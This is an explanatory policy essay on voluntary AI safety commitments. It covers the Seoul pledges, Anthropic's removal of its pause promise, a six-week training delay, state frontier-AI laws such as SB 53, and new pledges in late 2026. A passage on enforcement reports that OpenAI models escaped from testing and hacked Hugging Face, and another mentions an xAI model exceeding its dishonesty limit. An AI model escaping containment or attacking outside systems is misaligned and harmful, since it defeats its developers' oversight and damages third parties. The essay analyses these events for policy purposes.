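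### Did Anthropic break its Seoul promise?

The commitments gave nobody the authority to rule on this, so both readings that follow are interpretations.

On the strict reading, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is a breach of the Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV makes no exception for competitors, yet Anthropic now reserves the right to continue when it cannot reduce the risks enough and a competitor is careless. The preamble lets a company's "approaches" evolve, but on this reading that allows a company to change how it keeps the promise, not to abandon it. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that the policy "helps satisfy" its Seoul commitments, but left that statement out of version 3.0.

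On the lenient reading, halting is one of the approaches that the preamble allows to evolve, and Anthropic met the preamble's condition by publishing both the change and its reasons. Anthropic could also set its thresholds by marginal risk, which paragraph II leaves open. A model no more dangerous than competitors' models would then stay below the thresholds, and paragraph IV would never apply.

The strict reading is more convincing as a judgement of the written policy. If the preamble allowed a company to revise away the duty to stop, it would allow the same for every other duty, and the companies would have promised nothing. Anthropic also has not redefined its thresholds by marginal risk. It has said that it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, but that it may continue anyway. Its conduct is a separate matter, because a company breaks the core of paragraph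 IV by building or releasing a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic said in February that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

### The 2026 index

For the Future of Life Institute's July index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Anthropic also led on safety frameworks, with a B-, though the institute urged it to reverse the change to its pause commitment.

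The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made them conditional on competitors' actions. They called this a "moving goalpost". No company offered to pause first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify.

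The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral judge. Mistral, which received an F, objected to the treatment of open models and said that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, which depend on how much weight each reviewer gave to each indicator. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. In Anthropic's case, the texts support the reviewers' finding.

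### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

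This counts against the view that a company will stop only if it has promised to. It also shows that a developer can slow down alone for a while without losing its place, at least in its own estimation. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he did not return to the old position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than failing to make one model safe enough.

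The delay may not have slowed dangerous AI by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expected more from another measure in the essay, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Following that rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only lost time, though better protection of the weights could be worth having even without any delay.

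Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has begun to give some independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so those evaluators may be able to find out.

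## Are voluntary commitments enough?

Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down when nobody forces it to. Since July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained safety pledges from seven American AI companies, people have argued about whether governments should count on this. Most of the arguments about the Seoul commitments date from then.

### What pledges can do

Supporters usually argue first that voluntary commitments are faster than legislation. Castro and Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the 2023 pledges because governments can create and refine "soft law" much faster than statutes. The dates partly support this. Britain and South Korea secured their commitments less than seven months after Bletchley, while California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one only a year later.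 But fulfilling a pledge can take much longer than signing it. Six Seoul signatories had still published no framework nineteen months after promising one, by which time California had enacted its law.

A better argument, at least in 2024, was that the science was too young for fixed rules, though this argument gets weaker every year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical of pledges but acknowledges that companies can use them to try different approaches and to aim at something other than minimising legal risk. Nobody knew in 2024 how to set a good risk threshold, and a statute written that spring would have fixed some bad guesses in place. But an experiment is only useful if others can see how it went and copy what worked. The published frameworks did allow outsiders to compare companies, but the companies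 adopted few of each other's better provisions.

Pledges can also cross borders. An analyst at CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, noted that the seven companies that made commitments at the White House were most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems, so a few signatures covered a lot of the risk. Seoul added companies from China, the Emirates, France and South Korea, and no single legislature could have regulated them all as domestic companies. This was an achievement on paper, but none of the Chinese signatories appears to have published what it promised. Law can also cross borders, since the European Union's rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it has its headquarters.

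Finally, a voluntary pledge can become the basis for a law. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, strongly supported the 2023 pledges and hoped they would lead to binding measures. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 with the same expectation.

Computer Weekly asked the responsible British government department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough when companies had been slow to give its testers access. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that the agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global standards.

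### Evidence from the White House pledges

The eight White House commitments are almost the same as the eight "best practices" in the Seoul preamble, and ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had also made the White House commitments. How well companies kept those commitments is therefore a fair guide to how well they are likely to follow the Seoul practices.

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

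The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Five of those eleven (Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia) also signed the Seoul commitments.

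These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this got a zero, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Some of the zeros also went to companies that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. The 17% figure is weak evidence that companies guarded their weights badly, but much better evidence that the public could not tell how well they guarded them, a year or more after most of the companies signed.

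Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend targeting commitments by type of company, so that a chip maker and a model developer do not sign the same list. Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify compliance, for instance through a report six months after signing that sets out what the company did for each commitment and, ideally, which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise.

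The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the White House commitments because outsiders could see whether each company had published a framework by the deadline. They were little more precise, though, because each company chose its own thresholds and decided what was "appropriate".

### What pledges cannot do

The most obvious objection is that breaking a pledge carries no penalty and that usually nobody is responsible for noticing. A company can sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. Defenders reply that concern for reputation can partly substitute for a penalty, and it sometimes does. Google published its missing model card after critics complained, but a few months later xAI released Grok 4 without one, so the pressure seems to work mainly on companies that care about the criticism.

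Finance relies on more than reputation, because it also has industry bodies that supervise their own members. *Financial Crises Teach Us …* (Steele, 2026) concludes that these bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Seoul signatories did not set up even such a body.

Governments have limited power to demand more precise promises, because a company can walk away from negotiations over a voluntary text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest it compared and suggests this probably reflects bargaining with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Fewer than the sixteen companies that signed might have accepted a stricter text.

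Companies can also withdraw, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause. Governments change their minds too. President Biden's executive order on AI was binding, but his successor rescinded it, while nobody formally undid the 2023 pledges. This shows a weakness of executive orders, which any new president can revoke, but it is little evidence for the pledges, because companies may not be keeping them even though nobody has cancelled them. A joint halt would also require companies to act together, which is where Wang and colleagues say voluntary measures are least likely to succeed.

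The remaining worry is that pledges will take the place of laws. A public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing, and a government that would rather not legislate can cite that promise. It is hard to establish whether this has happened. President Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse over it, before he obtained any pledges of his own. California, New York and the European Union all passed laws after companies had made voluntary commitments. The companies that made the 2023 pledges intended to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. The danger seems real mostly where a government already wants to delay legislation.

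### How law took over the frameworks

The hope that pledges would serve as a template has held up best. CSIS compared nine texts up to June 2026, including the Seoul commitments, six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and reduce them.

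In Europe, the obligation comes from the AI Act of 2024. A developer can sign the Code of Practice as one way to show that it complies, but the Act's duties apply whether or not it signs. The EU's rules cover smaller models than the American ones do, and they also cover risks to society such as large-scale manipulation. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start imposing fines a year later.

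California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is closer to the Seoul commitments. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories promised something similar in the preamble to their commitments, but some then revised their frameworks without clear reasons, which could now be illegal in California.

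New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Legislators left out the stricter requirements. A July 2025 amendment to California's Senate bill would have made developers hire an outside evaluator, but the final text requires them only to disclose whether they used one. New York dropped the same requirement after fierce opposition. Of the three states, only Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined has such a provision. According to CSIS, the modest bills that mirror what the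 industry already does have become law, and the more ambitious ones have failed. The companies' frameworks gave legislators a starting point, but they may also have limited how much the laws require.

There has been little enforcement to judge any of this by. The most serious test came in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

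California's attorney general opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), then sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case doesn't prove that SB 53 works, because the charge is broader than failing to follow a published framework and a lawsuit is not yet a penalty. But it suggests that a state has other ways to act against a developer when a law on frameworks is not enough.

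### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves, which gives them an incentive to write vague ones. Suppose Norvane, the invented company from earlier, promises to release no model that answers more than one in twenty dangerous requests, while its competitor promises to apply "safeguards it considers appropriate". Both release models that answer one in twelve. Norvane has broken its framework and may be fined, but its competitor probably won't be, although the two models are equally dangerous.

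Real cases look much like this one. xAI released a coding model that exceeded its dishonesty limit. If it had done so five months later, when SB 53 was in force, the easiest way to protect itself would have been to delete the limit beforehand. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by relying on ambiguous wording in its framework, and under a law that enforces the wording, such ambiguity can save a company money.

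The law offers some protection by listing topics that a framework must address and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows it. But a company can address every topic in general terms without saying anything false. Still, the law can't be the main cause of vague frameworks, because most of them were vague before it existed, and it wasn't the reason Google DeepMind and xAI loosened theirs in 2025. It may make companies less likely to stop writing vague frameworks.

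Companies can also limit their exposure by keeping their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary text. This lets a company keep stating ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses, but the law then probably doesn't cover its more ambitious promises. Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause that had been in its voluntary policy.

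A legislature could deal with both problems by setting a minimum itself, such as a testable standard for safeguards. Outside auditors could also help, but only if they are allowed to judge whether a company's framework is good enough. If they checked only whether the company followed it, a vaguer framework would get a better report.

### The pledges of late 2026

The new laws did not put an end to pledges. Leading developers signed three more between late September and early December 2026.

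| Pledge | What the companies promise | Outside audit | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | A published framework with thresholds by a set date, and a halt if mitigations cannot keep risks below them | "As appropriate" | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (29 September 2026) | Four layers of controls and audits, with deadlines added in December | Promised without that qualification | None announced |
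| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) | Disclosure of known risks, common evaluation methods, means of shutting models down | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None stated |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Ten general principles | None reported | Unclear |

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the commitment's four layers. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

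This is firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside audits and, for these six companies, goes beyond what California requires. But the four layers set no risk threshold or point at which a company must stop, so an auditor could find every control working as intended on a model that no company should release.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

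Think tanks differ less over the commitment than one might expect. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Londoño does not support every voluntary scheme. *Cato’s Londoño*, also from the Cato Institute, criticises an unpublished voluntary government framework for testing AI and predicts that it "Won't Reassure Anyone".

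The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Outside audits were supposed to correct this flaw, but they will do so only if someone other than the company decides what the auditor examines.

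The Paris Call is harder to describe exactly, and even its published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists, and Google, Meta and xAI are on neither.

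The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork and go further in one respect. They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight, whereas at Seoul the companies were accountable only to themselves. How much this adds depends on whether a country has such standards. The developers' own promise on outside evaluation is much weaker, using the word "appropriate" twice in one sentence. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but do not specify when they would use them. The Seoul commitments included a condition for stopping but did not mention shutdown mechanisms.

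The Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the three, so it would be difficult to catch a company breaking them. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

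The Joint Commitment at least sets deadlines that outsiders can judge it by. In early December 2026, the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed that the internal safety teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators, which will check the controls, must be in place by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses either deadline.
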